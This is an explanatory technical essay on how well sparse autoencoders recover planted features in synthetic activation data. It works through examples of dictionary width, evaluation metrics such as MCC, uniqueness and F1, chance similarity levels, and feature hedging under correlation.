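# Sparse autoencoder width and the true number of features: what synthetic data shows

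## Synthetic features and the autoencoder that tries to find them

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger network to find out what the larger network represents. An activation is a vector, the list of numbers that one layer produces for one input. The autoencoder rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary that it learns in training. The method assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network stores each concept as a direction, called a feature, and that an activation is the sum of the features present, each scaled by its strength. *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"*, an introduction for newcomers, gives the example of an activation made of 2 parts "royal", 0.5 parts "male" and 3 parts "young", which one could read as "prince".

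The researcher chooses the dictionary's width, the number of directions it will hold, before training. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the number of features in the network is a separate quantity. Nobody knows this number for a trained language model, so a given width may be too small, about right or far too large.

No one can directly check a dictionary learned from a real model's activations, because there is no list of the true features to compare it with. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) gives this as the reason success is hard to measure. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) adds that without the true features, one cannot diagnose why an autoencoder scores badly. Synthetic activations avoid this problem. An experimenter picks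 some directions, mixes them by a known recipe, trains an autoencoder on the mixtures alone, and then compares its dictionary with the original directions.

Such an experiment shows what happens on data generated in the chosen way. The result may not carry over to a language model, because we don't know whether the model's features behave like the synthetic ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend a narrower use of synthetic data. They argue that an autoencoder design that fails on data built to satisfy the linear representation hypothesis is unlikely to work on a real network.

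### Making the data

The generator first fixes N true features. Each is a vector dᵢ of length one in a space of n dimensions, usually a random one: draw n normally distributed numbers and divide by the length of the result. These directions stay the same for the whole dataset. For every sample the generator then decides which features fire, and only a few do. Each feature that fires gets a positive magnitude cᵢ, every other feature gets cᵢ = 0, and the observed activation is the sum

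a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … , over all N features,

sometimes with a constant vector added. The autoencoder receives a and nothing else.

Suppose there are four features in three dimensions: d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0), d₃ = (0, 0, 1) and d₄ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). If feature 3 fires with magnitude 2 and feature 4 with magnitude 1, the activation is 2 × (0, 0, 1) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.6, 0.8, 2). But 0.6d₁ + 0.8d₂ + 2d₃ gives the same vector, so we can't tell from this sample alone whether features 3 and 4 produced it or features 1, 2 and 3 did.

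Experiments with this recipe vary widely in size. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, used 16 features in 8 dimensions, with exactly 3 active. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 100 features in 50 dimensions, with exactly 5 active, each with a magnitude of at least 0.5. An early report from Conjecture, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, used 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about 5 active at a time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. They recommend training autoencoders with only 4,096 latents on this data, arguing that autoencoders for language models always have fewer latents than the true number of features.

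### What the experimenter can vary

Four properties of the recipe matter for what follows, and the first is superposition. A space of n dimensions can contain at most n mutually perpendicular directions, so some features must overlap when N exceeds n. In the example above, d₄ has a cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of 0.6 with d₁ and 0.8 with d₂. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure superposition by averaging each feature's largest absolute cosine similarity with any other feature. The four-feature example scores (0.6 + 0.8 + 0 + 0.8)/4 = 0.55. Their benchmark scores about 0.15, because a high-dimensional space can contain many nearly perpendicular vectors.

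Overlap does little harm as long as few features fire at once. Shi and colleagues work through three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has a cosine similarity of −½. If one feature fires with magnitude t, the dot products of the activation with each direction are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and setting the negative values to zero leaves the correct answer. If all three fire equally, the vectors cancel and the activation is zero, the same as when nothing fires, so no method can tell the two cases apart from the activation alone.

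The second property is how often each feature fires. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which much of this research builds on, kept all features equally sparse in most experiments and varied their importance. Later generators tend to make some features common and others rare. In *SynthSAEBench*, the base firing probabilities range from 0.0005 to 0.4.

Features may also be correlated, firing together more often than they would by chance. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso produce these correlations by drawing one normally distributed number per feature, with the desired correlations among the numbers, and letting a feature fire when its number exceeds a threshold. A feature that should fire on 20 per cent of samples has a threshold of 0.84, which a standard normal number exceeds one time in five. The correlations change which features fire together without changing how often each one fires. Two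 features that each fire on 20 per cent of samples fire together on 4 per cent if they are independent and on 20 per cent if they are perfectly correlated.

Hierarchy is a stricter, one-sided dependence. A child feature, such as dog, can fire only when its parent, animal, fires, but the parent can fire alone. The generator enforces this by setting the child's magnitude to zero when the parent does not fire. A child drawn with probability 0.2 under an independent parent with probability 0.5 would therefore fire on only 10 per cent of samples, so the benchmark raises the initial probabilities to compensate. The benchmark has 128 family trees, each with one root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren, for a total of 10,880 features. The other 5,504 features are outside the hierarchy. Sibling features, such as dog and bird, never fire together.

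When synthetic data is realistic enough to have all four properties, it is hard to tell which of them caused a failure. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* used a simpler set-up, with four mutually perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and a single parent-child pair among them. Much of what is known about mechanisms comes from set-ups this small.

### The autoencoder and its loss

The autoencoder has L hidden units, which researchers call latents, and L is its width. Latent j has an encoder vector eⱼ, a threshold term tⱼ and a decoder vector wⱼ. Given an activation a, the encoder computes how strongly each latent fires,

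fⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ · (a − b) + tⱼ),

where b is a learned constant vector and ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The decoder then adds up the decoder vectors of the latents that fired:

â = b + f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … , over all L latents.

If training has gone well, the decoder vectors point along the true features and the values fⱼ give their magnitudes. A decoder vector scaled to length one is an atom of the dictionary.

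Training minimises, on average over the samples,

‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, with a coefficient λ that the researcher sets. In the example, a dictionary that contains all four true features can reconstruct (0.6, 0.8, 2) without error in two ways. The way that matches the planted features has activations 2 and 1, which sum to 3. The other has activations 0.6, 0.8 and 2, which sum to 3.4. The L1 penalty is therefore lower for the planted features, and this difference is the only reason to expect a sparse autoencoder to find true features.

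Doubling a decoder vector and halving its activation leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the penalty, so O'Neill and colleagues fix the length of every decoder vector at one. The penalty also makes activations smaller than their true values. For a single feature of magnitude c, the loss is (c − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = c − λ/2. With c = 2 and λ = 1, the latent's activation is 1.5, and a feature weaker than λ/2 produces no activation.

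Encoder and decoder vectors need not be equal, and with superposition it can help if they differ. Let latent 1 stand for feature 1 in the example, with b and the threshold term at zero. An encoder vector equal to d₁ would give 0.6 when feature 4 fires alone with magnitude 1, even though feature 1 is absent. The encoder vector (1, −0.75, 0) gives 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 in that case, and still gives 1 when feature 1 fires alone with magnitude 1. But when features 1 and 2 fire together at magnitude 1, it gives 0.25 instead of 1. O'Neill and colleagues proved that when there are more features than dimensions and two or more are active at once, no encoder consisting of one linear map and a simple nonlinearity can recover every sparse combination correctly, even where a slower algorithm could. Some experiments use a tied autoencoder, which forces the encoder and decoder vectors to be equal and so cannot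 adjust the encoder vectors to cancel interference from other features.

TopK autoencoders drop the L1 penalty and fix the number of active latents. On each sample, the encoder computes all L values, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, the autoencoder cannot use the three-term reading of (0.6, 0.8, 2). BatchTopK applies the same rule to a whole batch, keeping an average of k latents per sample. In a batch of two with k = 2, one sample may use three latents and the other only one, which suits data where the number of active features varies. Without a penalty on size, training also doesn't directly shrink the active latents' values. However, the researcher must now guess k instead of λ. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that when too few latents may fire, the autoencoder mixes correlated features into single latents and reconstructs the data better than it would with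 the correct latents.

### Three expectations about width

When N is known, one might expect a different outcome depending on whether L is smaller than, equal to, or larger than N. Conjecture's report described a version of all three outcomes as part of a method for estimating N by comparing dictionaries of different sizes.

If L is smaller than N, the autoencoder should keep the most useful features and ignore the others. *Broken Latents*, a study of small planted datasets, measures usefulness by how much the squared error grows when a feature is left out. For a feature that fires with probability p and magnitude m, this is about p × m², so the autoencoder should keep the L features with the largest p × m². A rare, strong feature with p = 0.05 and m = 4 scores 0.8, so it ranks above a common, weak one with p = 0.3 and m = 1, which scores 0.3. With an L1 penalty, learning a feature reduces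 the loss by p × (m − λ/2)², which puts weak features at a further disadvantage. Conjecture's report referred to the most common features rather than the most useful, but the two rules agree when all features fire equally strongly. The report also said that a small dictionary could instead learn combinations of correlated features. The expectation that the autoencoder simply keeps the most useful features requires features that fire independently and hardly overlap.

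An autoencoder with as many latents as there are features (L = N) does not always find every feature. *Natural representation of composite data with replicated autoencoders* (2019) expected one hidden unit per planted feature as soon as there were at least as many units as features, provided that one training parameter had a suitable value. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, and the autoencoders had 3,200 latents and the correct number of active ones, 20. Three of the four designs tested, including BatchTopK, explained 67 to 73 per cent of the variance in the data but recovered almost none of the features. TopK recovered nearly all of them when every feature fired equally often. So even when width and sparsity are both set correctly, the outcome depends on the training method and on how crowded the space is, and a fairly good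 reconstruction does not show that the autoencoder has found the features.

If L is larger than N, N latents should each represent one feature and the rest should die, meaning they never fire. Conjecture expected this, possibly with some repeated features, and found that dictionaries of one to eight times the true size still contained nearly all the planted directions. That result covers only the best match for each true feature, so it doesn't show what the other latents were doing. *Broken Latents* examined them in an L1 autoencoder with 8 latents, trained on 4 perpendicular and independent features. Only 2 latents were dead instead of the expected 4, so 2 surplus latents were still firing.

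### The planted number is a choice

Part of the difficulty is that the loss does not include N, and the training data contain only sums of features, which do not identify the directions the experimenter intended. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* encountered this problem with two pairs of features, x₁ and x₂, and y₁ and y₂. Every sample contained one x and one y, at equal strength in the first experiment, and a small network compressed the samples into two dimensions before the autoencoder received them. Only one of five trained autoencoders found even a single planted feature, and the dictionaries consisted mostly of directions for x–y pairs. A reader of the post explained that when an x and a y each fire with strength A, two separate latents incur an L1 penalty of 2A, while one latent pointing along their sum incurs a penalty of √2 × A, about 1.41A. The post's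 author agreed that the true features of that dataset were not the ones he had meant to plant.

By the same arithmetic, the number of atoms that minimizes the L1 loss can be well above N. For example, if four perpendicular features fire independently, always with magnitude 1, there are 15 combinations in which at least one fires. Because the magnitudes are fixed, a ReLU encoder can tell all 15 apart. A dictionary with one atom per combination then needs only one active latent per sample. Its L1 penalty is √2 when two features fire, √3 when three do and 2 when all four do, compared with 2, 3 and 4 for the planted dictionary, so the L1 loss favors 15 atoms over four. The number that minimizes the loss can also be below N, most simply when two planted features always fire together.

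## How recovery, merging, duplication and splitting are measured

Almost every score that compares a trained dictionary with the planted directions starts from a table of cosine similarities between each of the N true features and each of the L atoms. The scores differ in how they reduce this table to one number. This choice matters most when L and N are unequal, because the same dictionary can then score well on one measure and badly on another.

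For example, suppose there are four mutually perpendicular true features, d₁ to d₄, in a space of five or more dimensions, and an autoencoder with six latents. Latents 1 and 2 both have the decoder vector d₁. Latent 3 has d₂, latent 4 has 0.6d₂ + 0.8d₃, and latent 5 has d₄. Latent 6 is dead, but it still has a decoder vector, which happens to be perpendicular to all four features. Two latents therefore represent feature 1, and no latent represents feature 3 alone.

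### Scores from cosine similarities

Conjecture's report used the mean max cosine similarity, which is the average, over the N true features, of each feature's cosine similarity to its closest atom. Finding the closest atom requires a search because training puts the features into the dictionary in an arbitrary order. In the example, the values are 1, 1, 0.8 and 1, so the mean is a high 0.95 even though one of the four features is missing.

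This average ignores atoms that are not the closest to any feature, so Conjecture could apply it to dictionaries of any width. Adding an atom therefore never lowers a dictionary's score, even if the atom is useless, duplicates another or belongs to a dead latent. In a dictionary that is too narrow, mixing features can even score higher than matching them exactly. Two latents that exactly match two of the four features give similarities of 1, 1, 0 and 0, a mean of 0.5, while two that each lie halfway between a different pair of features give 0.71 for all four.

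The mean can also be taken over atoms, using each atom's cosine similarity to its closest feature. The six latents in the example then give 1, 1, 1, 0.8, 1 and 0, a mean of 0.80, or 0.96 without the dead latent. This mean reveals useless atoms but not missing features, since six copies of d₁ would score a perfect 1. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* notes the same asymmetry between two learned dictionaries, where comparing 768 latents with 1,536 yields 768 numbers in one direction and 1,536 in the other.

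The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) uses a one-to-one matching between features and atoms, so two features cannot share an atom. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the largest total absolute cosine similarity that any such matching can reach, divided by the number of pairs, min(L, N). The standard Hungarian algorithm finds the best matching. The example again scores 0.95, because no two features have the same closest atom.

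When features compete for the same latent, adding another latent can lower the MCC even though the dictionary has lost nothing. Suppose there are two perpendicular features and a single latent halfway between them. There is one pair, so the MCC is 0.71. If we add a second latent perpendicular to both features, the MCC falls to 0.35 because it now averages over two pairs, one of which has a similarity of zero. The mean max cosine similarity over features stays at 0.71. The gap between the two measures is usually smaller in large dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared separately trained language-model autoencoders and found that the mean max similarity was only slightly higher. The difference came from latents whose best partner already had a match.

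When L is smaller than N, the MCC average leaves out every feature without a partner. Song and colleagues report an MCC of 0.95 for 160 latents and 80 features, and 0.75 for 80 latents and 800 features. Both figures are averages over 80 pairs, so the lower one leaves out 720 features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) gives the extreme case, an artificial "oracle" whose decoder consists of the first 4,096 of the 16,384 features in *SynthSAEBench* and whose encoder returns their exact magnitudes. It scores an MCC of 1.0 with three quarters of the features missing. MCC is therefore reasonable for judging the latents an autoencoder has, but it does not measure the share of features found.

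Because the MCC uses absolute values, it counts an atom equal to −d₁ as a perfect match for feature 1. This was reasonable for Song and colleagues, who drew magnitudes from a normal distribution. Their features could have either sign, so an atom pointing the opposite way still described the right line. But when magnitudes are strictly positive, that atom is useless for reconstructing feature 1, because a latent's activation cannot be negative.

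Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also measure repetition, using a score called uniqueness. They find the closest true feature for each latent, count the different features found, and divide by L. With more latents than features, uniqueness cannot exceed N/L. The six-latent example scores 4/6, or 0.67, the highest possible at that width, despite the duplicate and the missing feature. With far fewer latents than features, the score is high almost automatically. If 4,096 latents were each matched at random to one of 16,384 features, uniqueness would be about 0.88.

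### Latents as detectors

All these scores use only the decoder vectors. A latent can have the right decoder vector and still fire on the wrong samples, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also treat each latent as a detector for its closest feature. Precision is the share of the latent's firings in which the feature is present. Recall is the share of the feature's firings in which the latent fires. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

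To compute these for the example, let feature 3 be a child of feature 2. Feature 2 fires with magnitude 3 on 20 per cent of samples. Feature 3 fires with magnitude 4 on 5 per cent, always with feature 2. When both are present, their sum 3d₂ + 4d₃ equals 5 × (0.6d₂ + 0.8d₃), so latent 4 alone can reconstruct both, and latent 3 fires only on the 15 per cent of samples where feature 2 fires without feature 3. Researchers call it absorption when the child's latent takes in the parent's direction and the parent's latent stops firing whenever the child is present. Suppose also that latents 1 and 2 both fire whenever feature 1 does, each supplying half of its magnitude.

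| Latent | Atom | Closest feature | Cosine | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | d₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | d₂ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.6d₂ + 0.8d₃ | 3 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | d₄ | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 (dead) | perpendicular to all | none | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 |

Absorption lowers latent 4's cosine similarity but not its F1, because the latent has the wrong atom but still detects its feature perfectly. Latent 3 has exactly the right atom but misses a quarter of its feature's firings, so only its F1 falls. An experimenter who reports only one of the two scores will miss one of these errors.

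Firing records also distinguish duplication from splitting when the atoms are the same. Latents 1 and 2 in the table are duplicates. If they instead divided feature 1's samples equally, with only one firing on each sample, their atoms would be unchanged, but each would have a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. In this kind of splitting, several latents each cover part of the cases in which one feature fires, so precision stays high but recall falls.

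The mean F1 in the example is 0.97 over the live latents, or 0.81 if the dead latent counts as zero. Because the mean is taken over latents, a feature with two latents counts twice, and a feature that isn't the closest match for any latent is left out. Chanin's oracle therefore also has a perfect F1.

### The MAIS-O43 definitions

An average of 0.95 could mean that every atom is slightly off or that most are exact and a few are badly wrong. MAIS-O43 avoids this by counting outcomes. It is an open problem in MAIS (Math for AI Safety), a research agenda by Lionel Levine, and it specifies an experiment in full, down to the optimizer and the definitions of success and failure. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, ran part of it. The data have 256 true features in 64 dimensions, and the dictionaries have 128, 256 or 512 latents. An atom is live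 if its latent's activation exceeds 10⁻⁸ on at least one evaluation sample. Cosine similarities keep their sign. The protocol has three outcomes:

- Recovery: every true feature can have an atom of its own with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95.
- Merge: a live atom lies within a distance of 0.05 of αdᵢ + βdₖ, for two different features and weights α and β of at least 0.1, while its cosine similarity with each of the two is at most 0.9.
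- Split: at least two live atoms have a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with the same feature.

In the six-latent example, recovery fails because the best atom for feature 3 reaches only 0.8. Latent 4 merges features 2 and 3, with α = 0.6, β = 0.8 and a distance of zero. Feature 1 is split.

Recovery is all or nothing, so a dictionary with 255 of the 256 features fails, and one with only 128 latents cannot succeed. Plascencia therefore also reports the matched-feature fraction, the share of true features that have a distinct atom at 0.95 or above, which is 0.75 in the example. Requiring distinct atoms rarely makes a difference at this threshold. A cosine similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees, so one atom can match two features only if they are within about 36 degrees of each other, a cosine similarity of at least 0.80. Random features in 64 dimensions are practically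 never that close.

The definition of a merge is much stricter than that of recovery. A recovered atom can have a component of up to 0.31 pointing away from its feature, but a merged atom can have at most 0.05 outside the plane of its two features. If latent 4 picked up a component of 0.1 in an unrelated direction, it would no longer count as a merge, although it would be just as mixed. An equal blend of three perpendicular features isn't a merge either. Nor is an atom with a cosine similarity of 0.925 to its closest feature, which is too close to that feature to be a merge but not close enough to be recovered. Plascencia reports no merges, which rules out clean two-feature mixtures, but a good deal of mixing could still be present.

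The protocol uses "split" for what others call a duplicate. Its definition doesn't depend on whether the two latents fire together or divide the samples between them, so it also covers splitting in the usual sense, provided that both atoms stay close to the feature. The two atoms don't have to be near copies of each other. If each lies 18 degrees from the feature, on opposite sides, their cosine similarity is only about 0.80.

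Absorption is mostly counted as merging. Plascencia cites a result from Levine's agenda that, for a dataset with one parent and one child feature, the best possible dictionary has one atom on the parent and one on the normalized sum of parent and child. If the two features are perpendicular and equally strong, the second atom has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, so it is counted as a merge. The mechanism stays the same when their relative strength changes, but the classification can differ. If the child's magnitude is more than about three times the parent's, the absorbing atom has a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the child and is counted as a recovered feature. If the parent's magnitude is more than three times the child's, the same atom is counted as a second copy of the parent, which makes the outcome a split.

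### What luck alone scores

A random atom is rarely exactly perpendicular to a true feature, and the best of several hundred random atoms may be fairly close to it. The squared cosine similarity between two random unit vectors in n dimensions follows a Beta(1/2, (n − 1)/2) distribution, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note in their analysis of how much random features overlap. If F is the cumulative distribution function of this distribution, the largest absolute cosine similarity between one feature and M random atoms is below x with probability F(x²)^M.

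The following figures are rough estimates, not published results. In 64 dimensions a single cosine similarity has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√64 = 0.125. The largest of 256 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean, which gives 0.35. For 512 draws it lies about 3.04 standard deviations above, which gives 0.38. The exact distribution has slightly thinner tails and lowers the second figure to about 0.37. With absolute values, as in the MCC, the best of 256 atoms reaches about 0.37 and the best of 512 about 0.39. (A shortcut that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso offer, the square root of ln M / n, is too low here: it gives 0.29 for 256 atoms.)

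Doubling the width raises the mean max cosine similarity by about 0.02 even if the autoencoder has learned nothing. That is small compared with the 0.14 rise in median best cosine that Plascencia measured between 256 and 512 latents in one setting. Chance similarity is much higher in smaller spaces. In 8 dimensions, the best absolute cosine similarity averages about 0.68 with 16 random atoms and about 0.74 with 32. One-to-one matching lowers the chance level for 16 features and 16 atoms to about 0.6, by a rough estimate. On data of this size, Song and colleagues report an MCC of 0.97 for a TopK autoencoder and 0.63 for an L1 autoencoder, so the L1 autoencoder may have done no better than chance.

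A threshold of 0.95 largely eliminates chance matches. Even in 8 dimensions, the probability that any of 16 random atoms comes that close to a given feature is well below 1%.

### Why explained variance measures none of this

Explained variance is the most common measure of an autoencoder's quality, and it can be computed for real networks as well as synthetic data. It equals one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the activations, so a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The formula includes only the activation a and the reconstruction â, not the true features, and the atoms affect it only through their sum.

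A dictionary can therefore reach 1 without containing any of the true features. Consider an autoencoder in 64 dimensions with 128 latents, two for each coordinate axis, pointing in opposite directions. If its encoder vectors equal its decoder vectors and it has no thresholds, it reproduces every activation exactly, but a random true feature has a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the nearest axis. About half of the latents fire on each sample. The L1 penalty or the limit k is meant to prevent such dense firing, but an L1 penalty that is too weak fails to do so. Conjecture found low reconstruction error together with poor feature recovery when the L1 coefficient was too small.

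An autoencoder can reconstruct its data well and be sparse, yet still fail to recover the planted features. The six-latent example reconstructs its data perfectly, apart from any shrinkage due to the penalty, although feature 3 is missing. When parent and child fire together, it needs only one latent, while the planted dictionary needs two. The recovery failures in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also occurred at the correct sparsity.

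Explained variance can also understate how well a dictionary matches the true features. In the earlier example, the L1 penalty shrinks a latent's activation from 2 to 1.5. If the latent's atom is exactly right and its feature fires on 10 per cent of samples, the mean squared error is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 and the variance is 0.36, so explained variance is 0.93.

Width makes the comparison even harder. A wider TopK autoencoder can always reproduce a narrower one with the same k by leaving its extra latents unused, so the best achievable explained variance never falls as the width L grows, regardless of how well the latents represent the true features.

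## Fewer latents than true features

An autoencoder with fewer latents than true features (L < N) keeps the most useful features when the features are perpendicular and fire independently. When the features are correlated, the latents for the kept features also include part of the dropped ones, so they represent the kept features slightly inaccurately.

### Which features the autoencoder keeps

Keeping the L features with the largest p × m² works when the features are perpendicular and independent, because the squared error is then a sum with one term for each omitted feature, and each term depends only on that feature.

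The learned constant b changes this rule a little. It can add the average amount of an omitted feature, p × m, to every reconstruction. This lowers the feature's contribution to the error from p × m² to its variance, p(1 − p) × m². The two are almost equal for rare features but differ a lot for common ones. A feature that fires on every sample with the same magnitude has zero variance, so the constant reproduces it exactly and it needs no latent, even if p × m² ranks it first.

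*Broken Latents* describes a test of the rule with 20 perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an autoencoder with five latents. The magnitudes fall in equal steps from 20 for feature 0 to 1 for feature 19, while the firing probabilities rise in equal steps to 0.3. Taking the lowest probability to be 0.015, the features near the top of the ranking have these values, with feature 12 added because it matters later:

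| Feature | Probability p | Magnitude m | p × m² | p(1 − p) × m² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.060 | 17 | 17.3 | 16.3 |
| 4 | 0.075 | 16 | 19.2 | 17.8 |
| 5 | 0.090 | 15 | 20.3 | 18.4 |
| 6 | 0.105 | 14 | 20.6 | 18.4 |
| 7 | 0.120 | 13 | 20.3 | 17.8 |
| 8 | 0.135 | 12 | 19.4 | 16.8 |
| 9 | 0.150 | 11 | 18.2 | 15.4 |
| 12 | 0.195 | 8 | 12.5 | 10.0 |

Both versions of the rule select features 4 to 8. The strongest feature, number 0, scores only 6.0 on p × m² because it rarely fires, and the most frequent, number 19, scores 0.3 because it is weak. The trained autoencoder learned exactly these five features, one per latent, whether it was tied or untied. When features are perpendicular, the best encoder vector for a latent points the same way as its decoder vector, so forcing the two to be equal does no harm.

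The selection was perfect, but the five kept features account for about 41 per cent of the total p × m² across all 20 features, so most of the data stayed unexplained.

The evidence at a larger scale is less direct. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders with 4,096 latents each on the 16,384 features of *SynthSAEBench*, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity. He assumed, but did not measure, that they learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent features. This assumption fits the rule because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave more frequent features slightly larger magnitudes, with means from 5.0 down to 4.0, so ranking by frequency gives almost the same order as ranking by p × m².

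Chanin's probing results offer some indirect support. He trained small classifiers to predict from a few latents whether a given planted feature was firing. For features among the first 4,096, classifiers that used 16 latents were more than 99 per cent accurate on almost every autoencoder. Classifiers that used fewer latents tended to predict better on autoencoders with a higher MCC, with a rank correlation of 0.70 for one latent and 0.76 for four. For the remaining 12,288 features, these correlations were only 0.01 and 0.23, as expected if most of those features had no latent.

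However, this boundary became less clear when Chanin changed the data so that features fired 1.5 times as often. The correlation for the omitted features, using 16 latents, rose from 0.23 to 0.73. His explanation is that a classifier can detect an omitted feature through the latents of correlated features. The MCC values, which ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, also rule out a clean selection.

### Copying or averaging

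A network with too few units could copy some features and ignore the others, or it could use a unit to represent the average of several. Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues (2023) studied this choice in a related problem in *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?* A "student" network with n hidden neurons learns to reproduce the output of a "teacher" network with k neurons, where n is smaller than k. The teacher's neurons have perpendicular input vectors and equal weight in the output, and the inputs are normally distributed.

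They proved that, for the smooth activation function erf, the best arrangement of copies and averages has n − 1 of the n student neurons each copy one teacher neuron and the last average all the rest. With 20 teacher neurons and five student neurons, four would copy and the fifth would average the other 16. In their simulations, training always reached this arrangement when n was below about 0.46k, where k is the number of teacher neurons. Above about 0.6k, each student neuron instead approximately copied a different teacher neuron, and none averaged the rest. Between these values, the result depended on the random starting weights. They found similar solutions with ReLU.

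A sparse autoencoder gains much less than a student network from averaging independent features. The teacher sums its neurons' outputs into a single number, so one student neuron can partly make up for many missing ones. In an autoencoder, perpendicular features contribute to the output in different directions. A latent spread evenly over r equally useful, independent features captures only 1/r of the variance of each, or one feature's variance in total, so the squared error is the same as if the latent had copied one of them.

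An L1 penalty breaks the tie in favour of copying. If each feature fires with probability p and magnitude 1, a latent that copies one feature has a mean activation of p, while a latent spread evenly over r features has a mean activation of √r × p. For two features that each fire on 20 per cent of samples, the means are 0.20 and 0.28. So Şimşek and colleagues' averaging neuron does not carry over to independent features in an autoencoder. Mixing features can reduce an autoencoder's error only if the features are correlated.

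### Why correlation leads to mixing

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) coined the term "hedging" for this kind of mixing, in which a latent takes in part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own. They studied it in the smallest possible case, with two perpendicular features, each of magnitude 1, and a single latent. Feature 1 fires on 25 per cent of samples. In the hierarchical version, feature 2 fires only when feature 1 does, on 20 per cent of those samples, or 5 per cent overall. Ideally, the latent would represent only feature 1, but after training, both its encoder and its decoder contained about a quarter as much of feature 2 as of feature 1.

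A short calculation, which is not from their paper, gives the same figure. Suppose there is no L1 penalty and the latent's decoder vector has length one:

w = cos θ d₁ + sin θ d₂.

The reconstruction b + f × w lies on a line through b in the direction w. For a given line, the best reconstruction of an activation is the nearest point on it, so the error is the squared distance from the activation to the line. ReLU doesn't prevent this, because b can be placed far enough back along the line that f never needs to be negative. The average squared distance is smallest when the line passes through the mean of the data in the direction of greatest variance, which is the first principal component, or the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix.

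Let p₁ and p₂ be the firing probabilities and p₁₂ the probability that both features fire. For features of magnitude 1, the covariance matrix has the entries

C₁₁ = p₁(1 − p₁), C₂₂ = p₂(1 − p₂), C₁₂ = p₁₂ − p₁p₂,

and the direction of greatest variance satisfies

tan 2θ = 2C₁₂ / (C₁₁ − C₂₂).

In the hierarchical case, C₁₁ = 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, C₂₂ = 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 and C₁₂ = 0.05 − 0.0125 = 0.0375. Then tan 2θ = 0.075 / 0.14 = 0.54, so θ is about 14 degrees. The child's share is tan θ = 0.25 times the parent's.

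The mixed latent reduces the average error because it reconstructs rare samples much better and common ones only slightly worse. A latent that points exactly along the parent leaves an error of about 0.90 when both features fire and almost none when the parent fires alone. With the mixed latent, the error falls to 0.55 on the 5 per cent of samples with both features and rises to 0.05 on the 20 per cent with the parent alone. The average error over all samples falls by a fifth, from 0.0475 to 0.0381.

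The learned constant also allows a single latent to exclude an independent feature. Without it, the best line would have to pass through zero, and the formula would use the average products of the magnitudes in place of variances and covariances. In the hierarchical case the share would hardly change, at 0.24, but for two independent features that fire on 25 and 20 per cent of samples, it would be 0.62.

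The formula also shows when hedging is severe. If the child is rare, its share is close to the probability that it fires given that the parent fires, so a child present in 5 per cent of the parent's firings would have a share of about 0.05. But if the two features have nearly equal variance, the denominator is close to zero, and even a weak correlation produces a large mixture. At exactly equal variance, any positive correlation puts the best latent halfway between them.

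### Four kinds of dependence

Chanin and colleagues trained single-latent autoencoders on four versions of the two-feature data. Feature 1 fires on 25 per cent of samples in every version, and only the probability of feature 2 changes. The table compares their findings with the share the formula predicts without an L1 penalty.

| Relation between the features | Probability of 2 when 1 fires | Probability of 2 when 1 does not fire | Predicted share of 2 | What the trained latent contained |
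|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | Feature 1 only |
| Hierarchical | 0.2 | 0 | 0.25 | About a quarter as much of 2 as of 1 |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.23 | Some of 2 with a weak L1 penalty, none with a strong one |
| Anti-correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.37 | A negative amount of 2 |

In the independent case, the latent was correct, but the constant b was not zero even though the data had no constant part. The constant pointed along feature 2 with a size of 0.2, the average amount of feature 2 in the data. Chanin and colleagues found this pattern consistently for features without a latent. They suggest treating the constant as a feature that is always on, which makes it the parent of every other feature.

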